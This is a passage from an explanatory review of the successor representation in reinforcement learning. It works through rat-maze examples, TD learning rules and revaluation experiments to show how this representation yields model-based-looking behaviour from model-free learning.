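# The successor representation and model-based-looking behaviour from model-free learning

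## Model-free and model-based learning, and how behaviour tells them apart

The successor representation is an idea from reinforcement learning, the study of how an animal, a person or a computer program can learn from rewards what to do. It is a learned prediction of which situations lie ahead and how soon, and it does not fit neatly into either of the two categories, model-free and model-based, that the field has distinguished for some twenty years. Model-free methods learn by trial and error which situations and actions lead to reward. Model-based methods learn how one situation leads to the next and use that to work out what to do. Psychologists had argued over a very similar distinction since the 1930s, and researchers still use modern versions of their experiments to tell the two apart in animals.

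### A small maze

For example, a rat starts a maze by entering either a left room or a right room. The left room has doors to boxes A and B, and the right room has doors to boxes C and D. Box A holds 4 food pellets, box C holds 10, and B and D are empty. A run ends when the rat reaches a box.

Each of these seven places is a *state*, and going left or taking a particular door is an *action*. The rat's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*, which may be partly random. The food it finds in a state is that state's *reward*.

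Food now usually counts for more than food later. The *discount factor*, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the weight of a reward once for every step of delay. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, gives three ways to interpret it. The agent may care more about the near future. Or there may be a chance of 1 − γ at every step that the task ends or changes, so distant rewards deserve less weight because the agent may never collect them. Or discounting may only be a way to make learning less noisy, which fits with how researchers tend to score trained agents without any discount.

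The *value* of a state is the discounted sum of future reward that the agent can expect from it under a given policy:

V(s) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …], with s₀ = s

Here R(s) is the reward in state s, and E is the average over random outcomes. With γ = 0.9, box C has a value of 10, the right room has a value of 9 for a rat that goes on to box C, and the start has a value of 8.1 for a rat that takes that route. The route through the left room to box A gives the start a value of only 3.24. Actions have values in the same sense, so at the start "right" has a value of 8.1 and "left" a value of 3.24. A rat that has these two numbers can choose well without looking ahead, but getting them is hard.

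### Learning values by trial and error

One property of the sum makes them learnable. The value of a state equals its own reward plus γ times the value of the state that follows. *Temporal-difference (TD) learning* turns this into a rule for correcting guesses. After each step from a state s to the next state s′, the agent makes the change

V(s) ← V(s) + α[R(s) + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is what the agent has just observed plus its discounted prediction for the next state, minus its previous prediction. The learning rate α sets how much each error changes the stored prediction.

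Suppose all values begin at zero, α is 0.5, and the rat runs right and into box C three times. On the first run, only the value of box C changes, from 0 to 5. On the second run, the right room leads to a state that now has a value, so its own value rises to 2.25. The value of the start rises only on the third run, to about 1. Value therefore spreads backwards from the food by one state per run. Jensen points to the same backward spread in recordings of dopamine neurons, which is a large part of why neuroscientists took the method seriously.

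The same rule can learn a separate number for each action. In the best-known version, Q-learning, the correction uses the number for the best action available in the next state, whichever action the rat then takes.

Suppose training has finished and all the numbers are correct. The experimenter empties box C and repeatedly puts the rat straight into it until the rat learns that the box is worth nothing. When the rat goes back to the start, it still runs right. Its number for "right" is still 8.1, because the rule corrects only the state the rat has just left, and the rat has not left the start since the food was removed. The rat can't correct the number by thinking either, because 8.1 is a total with no record of which box it came from. If the rat always takes the higher number, it will make four unrewarded runs before "right" falls below 3.24 and it turns left, and it would make more in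 a longer maze.

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) called model-free learning "caching". Using a cached value takes little computation because the agent only has to look it up, but the value is no longer linked to the outcomes that produced it.

### Computing values from a model

A model-based agent keeps different records: where each action leads, and what reward each state holds. Both describe a single step. Long-run values appear only when a choice is due, and the agent then computes them from the one-step records:

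Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max Q(s′, a′)

Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that the action leads to s′. The sum runs over all possible next states, and "max" picks the best action a′ in s′. Each Q on the right-hand side is calculated the same way, until the paths end. When box C loses its food, one entry in the records changes. On the rat's first run afterwards, the calculation gives 0 for "right" and 3.24 for "left", so the rat turns left.

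A model-based agent has to compute its plan when it makes a decision. The maze has only four paths to check, but an animal that looked ten steps ahead with four possible moves at each step would face 4¹⁰ sequences, a little over a million. In Jensen's simulations, a model-based agent learned a good policy from far less experience than a Q-learning agent but needed much more computing time per episode. Working backwards from the end states avoids listing every path, but the work grows with the number of states and the agent has to repeat it after every change. A common compromise is to search a few steps ahead and use a cached value for the rest.

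### Tolman's mazes and the devalued pellet

The experiments used to tell model-free from model-based learning began before the algorithms existed. In the first half of the twentieth century, the dominant theory in psychology held that learning strengthens a link between a stimulus and a response. Edward Tolman, working with rats at Berkeley, argued that they learn a "field map of the environment" (Dolan and Dayan, 2013, *Goals and Habits in the Brain*). Calling Tolman an early champion of model-based learning may be misleading, since Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that reading his famous 1948 article through later psychology badly distorts it. The strength of the experimental evidence doesn't depend on how that article is read.

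*Tell me why*, an article on episodic memory, summarises an experiment in which Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of hungry rats through a maze. One group found food at the end from the first day and improved steadily. Another never found food and improved little. The third found no food until the eleventh day, then soon caught up with the first group and even ran faster. These rats had been learning the maze without showing it, which psychologists call *latent learning*. A TD learner would learn nothing in those ten unrewarded days, because with no reward anywhere, every prediction and every error is zero.

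A sceptic could still object that rats that find food at the end of a run have at least travelled the path to it. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) addressed this objection in a simulation in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*. Their agent explores a grid maze at random, learns about a reward only by being placed at its location, and must then find the shortest path from the start. A TD learner failed this task even with one step of lookahead, because it would have had to discover the route from scratch.

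The *detour* task changes the paths but not the reward. *Formation of a Simple Cognitive Map by Rats* (Singer, Abroms and Zentall, 2006) describes an experiment in which Tolman and Honzik trained rats on three routes of different lengths to one goal box. When the experimenters blocked the shortest route, the rats took the next shortest. When the block was beyond the point where the two shorter routes joined, the rats went directly to the longest route, the only one still open. A rat that had just switched to its second choice would have run into the same block again. However, the rats already knew all three routes, so the experiment did not show that they could find a new one.

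The evidence that rats can work out new routes is weak. Tolman's best-known evidence came from the "sunburst" maze of 1946, in which 19 of 53 rats, with their usual path blocked, ran down an unfamiliar one that pointed almost straight at the food. Duvelle and Grieves (2026), in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, gathered 47 experiments with that design and found shortcutting above chance in only 17% of them. Singer and colleagues used a simpler maze, and 15 of their 20 rats chose the correct new path on the first test, though only after training in alleys with distinctive linings. The failure of the sunburst maze does not count against latent learning or the 1930 detour, which are separate findings.

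Rats in mazes can also steer by sight or smell, so later researchers studied the same question with a lever. In *reward devaluation*, a hungry rat learns to press a lever and then enter a food tray to collect a pellet. The experimenter then makes the pellets less appealing, by feeding the rat its fill of them or by pairing them with illness. When the rat gets the lever back, no pellets arrive, so it cannot learn anything new about what pressing brings. A rat that relies on a cached value should press as before, while one that works out where pressing leads should press less.

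According to Daw and colleagues, moderately trained rats press less after devaluation, while rats trained extensively on one lever and one food carry on pressing. With two actions and two foods, even extensively trained rats stay sensitive to devaluation. They explained the pattern by supposing that the brain runs both kinds of learner and lets the less uncertain one control behaviour. The model-based learner makes better use of scarce experience, because one observation immediately affects the computed value of every state, so it controls behaviour early in training. Its long calculations add noise, so with practice the model-free learner's cached values take over, especially for actions further from the reward. Damage to different parts of the rat brain abolishes one pattern and spares the other, which fits the idea of two systems.

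### Three kinds of revaluation

Modern versions of these tests have three stages. The subject first learns a task from its starting point. Something far from the start then changes, and the subject encounters the change only on trials that begin partway through. Finally, the subject chooses from the start again. For example, in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) gave people 24 learning trials from the first state of a ten-state task, nine trials that began in later states, and five test trials from the first state with no feedback about whether the choice was right. They also included a control condition that added a new reward but left the best path unchanged, to detect people switching paths merely out of restlessness.

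The tests differ in what changes. In *reward revaluation*, a reward changes, but every door leads where it did before, and the subject can keep behaving as it always has in the later states. The emptied box C, devaluation and latent learning are all examples.

In *transition revaluation*, the rewards stay the same but a link between states changes. Suppose the experimenter swaps where two doors lead, so that the left room's door to box A now opens onto box C and the right room's door to C now opens onto A. The rat learns this by being placed in each room a few times. When it returns to the start, it should now go left. The detour task is another example, as is an older test called contingency degradation, in which food begins to arrive just as often without a lever press as with one.

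In *policy revaluation*, the experimenter puts 20 pellets in box B, which had always been empty. Only this reward changes, and all the doors lead where they did before. The trained rat would have gone from the left room to box A, so the new food makes "left" the better choice at the start only if the rat also plans to choose box B once it gets there. Musial and colleagues define the test as a distant change of reward in a state that the subject has rarely visited from the start, for instance because it was empty.

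A model-free learner fails all three tests because it has not run from the start since the change. A model-based learner passes all three if it has learned the local facts. Russek and colleagues stress that this is a difference in kind, since a faster learning rate does not help a model-free learner without relevant experience.

From this, researchers drew the standard inference that an animal or person that adjusts correctly without travelling the path from the start to the change again must be using a model. According to *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, a study of learning in neural networks and people, both reward and transition revaluation traditionally served as measures of model-based learning. In an experiment that Dolan and Dayan review, Jan Gläscher and colleagues taught people the links in a two-step task before telling them what the end states were worth. The participants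 chose sensibly straight away, which the researchers attributed to their using a model.

The argument works by elimination, so it holds only if model-free and model-based learning are the only candidates. Daw and colleagues described caching and search as opposite extremes of a trade-off, and the successor representation lies between them. An agent can acquire it by TD learning, without estimating a one-step model, and can still change its choice at once when a distant reward changes. This casts doubt on the standard inference from such behaviour to model-based learning.

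## What the successor representation is and how it is learned

The successor representation is a table of how often, and how soon, an agent can expect to visit each state from each starting state. The agent stores the rewards in those states in a separate list, and multiplying the table by the list gives the value of each state. A cached value instead combines the expected visits and the rewards in a single number.

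### A table of expected visits

The next maze has one box fewer than the last. From the start, S, a rat can go left (action L) into room X or right (action R) into room Y. Room X has one door, to box A, which holds 10 pellets. Room Y has two doors, one to box B, which is empty, and one to box C, which holds 4 pellets. A run ends when the rat enters a box, and the discount factor γ is still 0.9. The rat has learned the maze, so it goes left at S, and if it is ever in Y it takes the door to C.

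The successor representation, M, has one entry for every pair of states. The entry M(s, s′) is the discounted number of visits to s′ that the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows its policy:

M(s, s′) = E[1{s₀ = s′} + γ1{s₁ = s′} + γ²1{s₂ = s′} + …], with s₀ = s

The symbol 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 when it is false. A visit to s′ therefore adds 1 if the agent is there now, 0.9 if it gets there in one step, and 0.81 if it takes two. The rat starts in S, reaches X after one step and A after two, so the table's row for S has 1 for S, 0.9 for X, 0.81 for A, and 0 for Y, B and C.

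If discounting is treated as a 1 − γ chance that the task ends at each step, M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ before the end. Entries can be larger than 1 because an agent may return to the same place. In *Predictive representations*, Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) computed M for a small maze with a goal. For an agent that moved at random, the entry for one nearby square was 5.97 and the entry for a more distant one was 0.16. For an agent that took the shortest path to the goal, the same two entries were 1.0 and 0.66, and the entries for squares off the path were 0. M therefore depends on the policy as well as on the layout of the maze.

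Getting from M to values takes one rearrangement. The reward at step t is R(sₜ), and it equals a sum over all states in which only the agent's actual state counts: R(sₜ) = Σ 1{sₜ = s′}R(s′). Putting this into the definition of value, and then adding up by state instead of by step, gives

V(s) = E[Σₜ γᵗ Σ 1{sₜ = s′}R(s′)] = Σ E[Σₜ γᵗ 1{sₜ = s′}] R(s′) = Σ M(s, s′)R(s′)

where the sums without a subscript run over all states s′. Only the order of addition has changed. In the first form the agent moves through its future one step at a time and collects whatever is there. In the last it goes through the states one at a time and multiplies the reward in each by the discounted visits it expects to make. The shorthand for the result is V = MR.

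The rat also has to compare actions, so it needs a row for each thing it could do at S. M(s, a, s′) is the discounted number of visits to s′ if the agent takes action a in s and follows its policy from then on. For the maze, the full set of rows is:

| Row | S | X | Y | A | B | C | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L at S | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |
| R at S | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 3.24 |
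| X | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

The last column comes from multiplying each row by the rewards (A = 10, C = 4, everything else 0). This gives 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 for L and 0.81 × 4 = 3.24 for R, so the rat goes left. These are the same two numbers as in the earlier maze, with left and right swapped.

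### The matrix behind the table

Let T(s, s′) be the probability that the agent moves from s to s′ in one step under its policy. It depends on both the policy and the layout through T(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s)P(s′ | s, a), where π(a | s) is the probability that the agent chooses action a in state s and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that this action takes it to s′. Multiplying T by itself gives the two-step probabilities, so the entry for S and A is 0 in T and 1 in T². The rows for the three boxes are all zeros because the run ends there.

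Adding up the present moment, the next step, the step after that and so on, each with its discount, gives

M = I + γT + γ²T² + γ³T³ + …

where I is the identity matrix, which has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere. Multiplying this whole series by γT and then adding I gives back the same series, so M = I + γTM. Moving the last term to the left gives (I − γT)M = I, and therefore

M = (I − γT)⁻¹

The inverse exists because γ is below 1. Written out for a single entry, the equation M = I + γTM is a recursion:

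M(s, s′) = 1{s = s′} + γ Σ T(s, s″)M(s″, s′)

In words, the expected discounted number of visits to a state is 1 if the agent is there now and 0 otherwise, plus γ times the number expected from the next state. For visits to A starting from S, the recursion gives 0 + 0.9 × M(X, A) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, as in the table.

Carvalho and colleagues, like the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), start counting from the next state and leave out the present one. The matrix then becomes T(I − γT)⁻¹, the row for L has 1 for X and 0.9 for A, and the two actions are worth 9 and 3.6 instead of 8.1 and 3.24. Every future reward is discounted by one step less, so the rat's choice stays the same. The difference matters mainly when combining an update rule from one paper with a formula from another.

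### What Dayan wanted it for

The matrix was not new. Gershman, Moore and colleagues (2012) point out in *The Successor Representation and Temporal Context* that it is essentially the fundamental matrix from the theory of Markov chains, which are random sequences in which the next state depends only on the present one. Peter Dayan named it and introduced it to reinforcement learning in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (1993). That paper was about generalisation, meaning how an agent should carry over what it learns about one state to others. Carvalho and colleagues write that the purpose was to cope with tasks that share a layout but differ in their rewards, which is how most people use the representation now but not quite how Dayan presented it.

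An agent that stores a separate value for each state learns nothing about one state from visiting another, which is wasteful when there are many states. An agent can instead describe states by features that several of them share, but how well this works depends on which states have similar descriptions. Dayan proposed that, for predicting future reward, two states should have similar descriptions when similar states follow them, and a row of M describes a state in this way.

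Dayan illustrated this with a navigation task. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (Machado, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar example, in which an agent with access to its coordinates moves around a space with walls. Because of the walls, the agent may reach one place much sooner than another that is just as far away in a straight line. The rows of M reflect how the agent moves through the space, so they represent the place it reaches sooner as closer.

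The same thing shows up in the rat's maze. In *Design Principles of the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman measured how different two states are by the straight-line distance between their rows of M. If each state is instead represented by one unit that is on in that state and off everywhere else, every pair of states is 1.41 apart. The rows of M for S and X are only 1.01 apart, because the rat goes from S to X and on to A. The rows for rooms X and Y are 1.90 apart, though both rooms are one step from the start, because the paths from them never meet.

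Dayan's earlier conference paper, *Navigating through Temporal Difference*, already contained most of the idea. Dayan simulated an agent looking for a goal on a grid with a barrier across part of it, using one input unit for each square. A second set of units learned to predict the discounted future activity of the first set, that is, how soon and how often the agent would be on each square. The prediction from one square to another directly across the barrier was low because the agent had to walk around. When the agent received these predictions as extra inputs for learning values and actions, it learned significantly faster.

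Some of these agents first wandered for 6,000 steps without reward, like the rats in Tolman's latent-learning experiment. The paper presents the prediction units as a way to learn from such a period without building a complete map.

Dayan also found a drawback. Early in training, while the agent still moved at random, the predictions spread out smoothly from each square and stopped at the barrier. After 2,000 rewarded iterations, the agent took an almost perfect route. The prediction for a square r steps along that route was γʳ, and the predictions for all other squares were approaching zero. Dayan called this a "severe limitation", since the agent had largely lost what it had learned about the rest of the grid. Similarly, M(Y, B) is 0 in the rat's maze, although the rat could go through the door from Y to B at any time.

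### Learning the table one step at a time

An agent that knew T could compute M by inverting a matrix. Gershman and colleagues object that the agent would first have to learn T, and that the inversion is expensive. TD learning avoids both steps. After moving from s to s′, the agent changes the whole row for s:

M(s, ·) ← M(s, ·) + α[1ₛ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)]

Here M(s, ·) is the row of M for state s, and 1ₛ is a row with a 1 in the column for s and 0s elsewhere. The rule is the same as the one for values, except that 1ₛ replaces the reward R(s) and a stored row replaces the stored value. The error in the brackets is therefore a vector, with one number for each state the agent might visit. A positive number means the agent has underestimated its future visits to that state, and a negative one means it has overestimated them. Once M is correct, the errors average to zero, because the recursion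 above holds on average at every step.

Blier, Tallec and Ollivier (2021) note in *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* that M(s, s′) is the value s would have if s′ held a reward of 1 and every other state held none. This is another way to understand why the same rule works. The agent is learning one value for each possible location of the reward, all from the same steps. It needs no real food to do this, so learning begins with its first step.

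Suppose the rat starts with a table in which each state predicts only itself, as in Russek and colleagues' simulations. The learning rate α is 0.5, and the rat runs left four times, then six more times.

On the first run, the step from S to X changes the row for L. The target is 1 for S plus 0.9 times the row for X, which so far has only a 1 for X itself. The entry for X rises from 0 to 0.45, halfway to its target of 0.9. The entry for A stays at 0, because X does not yet predict A. The rat's next step, from X to A, raises the entry for A in the row for X to 0.45. On the second run, the target for A in the row for L is therefore 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.405, and the entry moves halfway there.

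| After run | L predicts X | L predicts A | X predicts A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.675 | 0.203 | 0.675 |
| 3 | 0.788 | 0.405 | 0.788 |
| 4 | 0.844 | 0.557 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 0.899 | 0.801 | 0.899 |
| Final value | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 |

Even if the rat has not eaten anything, predictions spread backwards from A by one state per run, as values did in the previous maze.

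On the right-hand side, an entry goes down. Suppose the rat runs right four times, taking the door to B on the first run and the door to C on the other three. After the first run, the row for Y has 0.45 for B and 0 for C. The second run raises the entry for C to 0.45 and halves the entry for B to 0.225. After the fourth run, the row for Y has 0.788 for C and 0.056 for B. The row for R lags behind, with 0.405 for C and 0.152 for B. If the rat keeps choosing C, R's entries for C and B will approach 0.81 and 0.

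For an agent with several actions in every state, the rule needs a row for each state and action, and the correction uses the row for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next:

M(s, a, ·) ← M(s, a, ·) + α[1ₛ + γM(s′, a′, ·) − M(s, a, ·)]

*Reinforcement Learning* compares this rule with SARSA, a relative of Q-learning that updates an action's value using the value of the next action taken, even if it is not the best one. The estimates from both rules therefore reflect the policy the agent is following, including any odd choices it makes.

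Learning M in this way is model-free by the usual definition, because the agent never estimates one-step transitions and instead stores long-run totals, which it updates with a TD rule. Yet Russek and colleagues concede that the label is arguable, since M is itself a kind of long-run model of transitions. The TD errors also concern which states occur rather than how much reward arrives, and *A neurally plausible model learns successor representations in partially observable environments* (2019) points out that researchers usually associate such errors with model-based learning. Whatever the label, the agent cannot read off where a particular door leads, as a model-based agent can, because every entry in M is a total over all the steps ahead.

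### Learning from longer stretches of experience

One state per run is slow. An *eligibility trace* lets a single step correct the rows of several earlier states. Each state has a trace, e, which is a fading record of how recently the agent was there. At every step, all the traces shrink by a factor of γλ, where λ is a number between 0 and 1, and the trace of the present state then goes up by 1. The agent computes the same vector of errors as before, but applies it to every row in proportion to the trace:

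M(i, ·) ← M(i, ·) + α e(i)[1ₛ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·)], for every state i

With λ = 0, only the present state has a trace, so the update is the same as under the plain rule. With λ = 1, the step from X to A on the rat's first run to the left produces an error of 0.9 in the column for A. The trace of X is 1, and the trace of S has shrunk to 0.9. The entry for A in the row for X rises to 0.45 as before, but the entry for A in the row for S also rises on this run, to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405. Without traces, the rat needed three runs to reach that value.

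Gershman and colleagues use a sequence in which state A appears, state B follows four times in a row, and then A returns and leads to state C. The prediction of B from A rises with each repeat of B, even though A has not occurred again. When A returns and C follows, the error is negative and the prediction of B drops. So the learned link between two states can change without the agent travelling directly from one to the other. The traces that make this possible fade quickly, though, so they only cover states the agent has visited recently.

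Blier and colleagues describe two further ways to learn M faster. After a step from S to X, the usual rule adds S to the front of every path the agent knows from X. M also satisfies M = I + γMT, which gives a rule that extends paths at the back. If the rat knows that S leads to X with a weight of 0.9, it can learn from a step from X to A that S leads to A with a weight of 0.9 × 0.9. Blier and colleagues proved that mixing the two rules improves the long-run speed of learning when M is stored as a table and the learning rates are very small. A third rule joins known paths end to end, doubling their length with each update, but it works less well with noisy experience.

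Some agents learn the transition probabilities T anyway and can compute the successor representation from them. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026), for instance, gives both the TD rule and a matrix inverse for cases where the agent already knows T.

### Learning the rewards

The agent must also learn the rewards, as a set of weights w with one weight per state, so that V(s) = Σ M(s, s′)w(s′).

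The simpler way is to correct the weight for a state towards the reward the agent finds there:

w(s) ← w(s) + α[R(s) − w(s)]

If the experimenter puts the rat straight into box A three times and α is 0.5, w(A) goes from 0 to 5, then 7.5, then 8.75. The value of going left rises too, to 4.05 after the first visit, although the rat has not been back to the start. The representation interests psychologists because it allows this change.

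The other way is ordinary TD learning of values, with the row of M in place of a label for the state. The agent computes the usual reward prediction error, δ = R(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), and shares it out among the weights:

w(i) ← w(i) + α δ M(s, i), for every state i

If M is correct and learning continues until it converges, both methods arrive at the true rewards. Russek and colleagues used the second because it also gives sensible values while M is still incomplete. Suppose the rat has made one run to the left, so that X predicts A with a weight of only 0.45, and it already knows that A holds 10 pellets. The value of X is then 4.5, when it should be 9. On the step from X to A, δ is 9 − 4.5 = 4.5. With α at 0.5, w(X) rises to 2.25, w(A) rises to about 11, and the value of X rises to 7.2. That value is better, but the weights no longer match the rewards, since w(X) is 2.25 although X is empty.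 Further learning removes the error as M fills in.

The second rule also produces the generalisation Dayan wanted. Suppose M is complete and the rat finds an unexpected pellet in room X, so that δ is 1. With α at 0.1, w(X) rises by 0.1 and w(A) by 0.09. The value of X rises by 0.181 and the value of S by 0.163, while the value of Y does not change. A learner that described each state only by its own label would have changed only its value for X. However, the second rule wrongly gives A some of the credit for a pellet found in X, and the rat will have to correct that later. The simpler rule would have given all the credit to X.

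Rewards sometimes depend on the action as well as the state, as when a rat gets a pellet only if it presses a lever. Russek and colleagues handle this with a larger matrix, H, which counts future visits to pairs of a state and an action. The value of an action is Q(s, a) = Σ H(sa, s′a′)R(s′, a′), where the sum runs over all such pairs. The agent learns H and its weights by the same rules.

### What it costs to store and to use

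A table of values for S states has S numbers, and M has S². M therefore has 36 entries instead of 6 for the rat's maze, and 10,000 instead of 100 for the 100-square grids that Russek and colleagues simulated. Each square in those grids has four available moves, so a separate row for each move raises the count to 40,000. H has 400 × 400 = 160,000 entries. Each learning step also changes a whole row, whereas a TD learner of values changes one number.

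The successor representation reduces the computation an agent needs when it has to choose. The agent finds the value of an action with a single dot product, multiplying each entry in the action's row by the weight for that state and adding the results. To compare L and R, the rat does this twice, with six multiplications each time, most of them by zero. The number of operations doesn't grow with the number of steps to the food, because the agent did the looking ahead while it was learning. An agent with a one-step model has to look ahead at the moment of choice. If it works through all the states, each sweep takes a number of operations proportional to the number of actions times S², according to Carvalho and colleagues, and the agent usually needs several sweeps.

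A successor representation table for a task with a million states would need a trillion entries, and an agent would have to visit each state many times to learn its row accurately. Large problems therefore call for versions that use shared features and neural networks.

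## Which changes it adapts to and which it does not

The ability of an agent with a successor representation to adapt to a change depends on whether the change affects its table of expected visits or its list of rewards. The rat's maze can illustrate each kind of revaluation. The trained rat goes left from S, through X, to the 10 pellets in A. On the right, Y has doors to the empty box B and to the 4 pellets in C, and the rat habitually takes the door to C.

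Imagine three rats with this training. One stores only cached values. Another stores the table M and the reward weights, and learned both from experience. The third stores a one-step model of where each door leads and what each box holds. Each rat encounters a change only in the place where it happens, and then has to choose at S. These are the values they compute for L and R:

| Change | Cached values | Successor representation | Model-based |
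|---|---|---|---|
| None | L 8.1, R 3.24 | L 8.1, R 3.24 | L 8.1, R 3.24 |
| A falls to 1 pellet | L 8.1, R 3.24 | L 0.81, R 3.24 | L 0.81, R 3.24 |
| X leads to C, and Y's usual door to A | L 8.1, R 3.24 | L 8.1, R 3.24 | L 3.24, R 8.1 |
| B rises to 20 pellets | L 8.1, R 3.24 | L 8.1, R 3.24 | L 8.1, R 16.2 |

### Three changes in the small maze

If the experimenter leaves only one pellet in A and puts the rat straight into that box a few times, the rat's weight for A falls towards 1. Nothing else needs to change. The row for L still correctly has 0.81 for A, so the value of L falls towards 0.81 and the rat goes right. With a learning rate of 0.5, two visits to the box are enough. The weight for A drops from 10 to 5.5 and then to 3.25, which makes L worth 2.63, less than the 3.24 for going right. The rat with cached values keeps its 8.1 for L, as the rat in the first maze did when its box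 was emptied.

Now suppose A has its 10 pellets back, but the door in X opens onto C, and the door the rat usually takes in Y opens onto A. The experimenter puts the rat in X and in Y until it has learned this. The row for X now has 0.9 for C, and the row for Y has 0.9 for A, so the rat correctly values X at 3.6 and Y at 9. But at S it uses the rows for L and R, which haven't changed because the rat has not started from S since the swap. It goes left and finds 4 pellets when it could have had 10.

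The successor representation is no better than cached values at recovering from this. With a learning rate of 0.5, the rat's next three runs to the left bring L down to 5.67, 4.46 and 3.85. A rat with cached values would get the same numbers if it had also learned the new values of the two rooms. L approaches 3.24, which is also the outdated value of R, but never falls below it. A rat that always chose the side with the higher value would therefore go left forever, and it would discover its mistake only if it explored the right side.

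For the last change, the doors go back to normal and the experimenter puts 20 pellets in B. The rat is then placed in B, and its weight for B rises to 20. But the row for R has 0 for B, because the rat always went from Y to C, so the 20 pellets add nothing to the value of R. The rat goes left, although going right and then to B is worth 0.81 × 20 = 16.2.

The same rat might choose correctly in Y. If it had once gone through the door to B and stored a row for that action, it would value that door at 0.9 × 20 = 18 and the door to C at only 3.6. It cannot use these values at S because the row for R assumes that it will go on to C.

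Room Y used to be empty, like B, but if 10 pellets appeared there, R would rise to 9 + 3.24 = 12.24 and the rat would go right at once, because its usual route to C passes through Y. So the problem with B isn't that it used to be empty. Musial and colleagues call the change in Y goal-state revaluation and count it among the changes that a successor representation can handle.

How badly the rat does with the 20 pellets in B depends on how fixed its policy had become. If it used to take the door to B with probability p, it would value R at 0.81 × (20p + 4(1 − p)), which is more than 8.1 whenever p is above 0.375. A rat that learned its table while wandering at random would value R at 9.72 and choose correctly. Likewise, in Musial and colleagues' simulations of their ten-state task, an agent that had built its table from random choices did about as well on policy revaluation as on reward revaluation,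 but still failed when the links between states changed.

### Simulations on larger mazes

Russek and colleagues tested an agent that learns M by TD learning, running it 500 times on each of their grid tasks. In the latent-learning task, which the agent that learned values by TD had failed, this agent first wandered for 25,000 steps. It then learned about a reward of 10 by taking a single step from the rewarded square 20 times. When it multiplied M by its new weights, the resulting values gave the shortest path from the start with no further learning.

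The same agent failed the detour task. It explored for 10,000 steps and made five runs from the start to a reward, and then a wall blocked the route. Its only experience of the wall was trying to step through it 40 times from the adjacent square, which corrected only that square's row. The squares between the start and the wall kept their old rows and high values, so the agent would have walked up to the wall before looking for another route. The agent also failed a policy revaluation test. It learned to head for a reward of 10, and was then placed on another square, where it found a reward of 20.

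These agents chose by comparing the values of neighbouring squares and had no separate rows for actions. That method would have handled the swapped doors in the rat's maze, because X and Y are next to S and the rat has correct values for both. The wall on the grid was further from the choice. A fair test of transition revaluation therefore has to put the change more than one step beyond the choice.

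Russek and colleagues also varied the algorithms' settings, such as the learning rates. Some settings made a successful algorithm fail, but none made a failing algorithm succeed. With the swapped doors, even a learning rate of 1 changes nothing, because a learning rate multiplies an error and the row for L produces no error until the rat leaves S. Changing the discount factor doesn't help either. With the outdated rows, L is worth 10γ² and R is worth 4γ², so L looks better for every γ. An eligibility trace updates only states the rat has visited recently, and the rat began these trials in X or Y. The claim that no setting makes a failing algorithm succeed is a little weaker for policy revaluation, since an agent that explores enough, like the rat with p above 0.375, keeps some weight on the places it rarely visits.

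Even latent learning, which the successor representation can explain, depends on what the agent did while it explored. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, trained a neural-network version for 50 trials without reward and then 50 with it. Some agents ended each unrewarded trial at the future goal, others wandered for a fixed time from several starting points, and a third group ended their trials at the wrong place. All of them later learned faster than agents with no exploration. Those that had stopped at the future goal learned fastest, because their successor representations already predicted many visits there. Rats showed a similar advantage in an older experiment by Karn and Munn. An agent that learned values directly from replayed experience did not show this advantage.

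Part of the difference between the groups may come from an unusual feature of the simulation. When trials ended at a fixed place, the agent also replayed staying at the goal, which raised the predicted visits to it. The wandering agents had no such extra replay.

### What a failed test shows

Failing a test is weaker evidence about what a learner can do than passing it, because a learner that can pass may still fail under some settings. In simulations by Musial and colleagues, the successor representation passed the reward revaluation tests and failed the others when discounting was strong, but it failed every kind of revaluation when discounting was weak.

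A model-based learner can also fail when links change, because it learns about links slowly. Suppose a model-based rat has a learning rate of 0.1 for where doors lead, and the experimenter swaps the doors and then puts the rat in X and Y three times each. The rat now gives the old destinations a probability of 0.729 and the new ones 0.271. L is then worth 6.78 and R is worth 4.56, so the rat goes left, just like the rat with the successor representation. Musial and colleagues simulated such a learner, with a learning rate of 0.9 for rewards and 0.3 for links. It did well on every test in which a reward changed, but badly when the links changed.

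Two results can distinguish these explanations. The slow model-based rat would switch to R after seven visits to each room, but the rat that learned M by TD learning would not switch however often the experimenter put it in the rooms. Slow learning about links also doesn't explain a failure to respond to the 20 pellets in B, since no link changed there.

### The two-step task cannot separate the two

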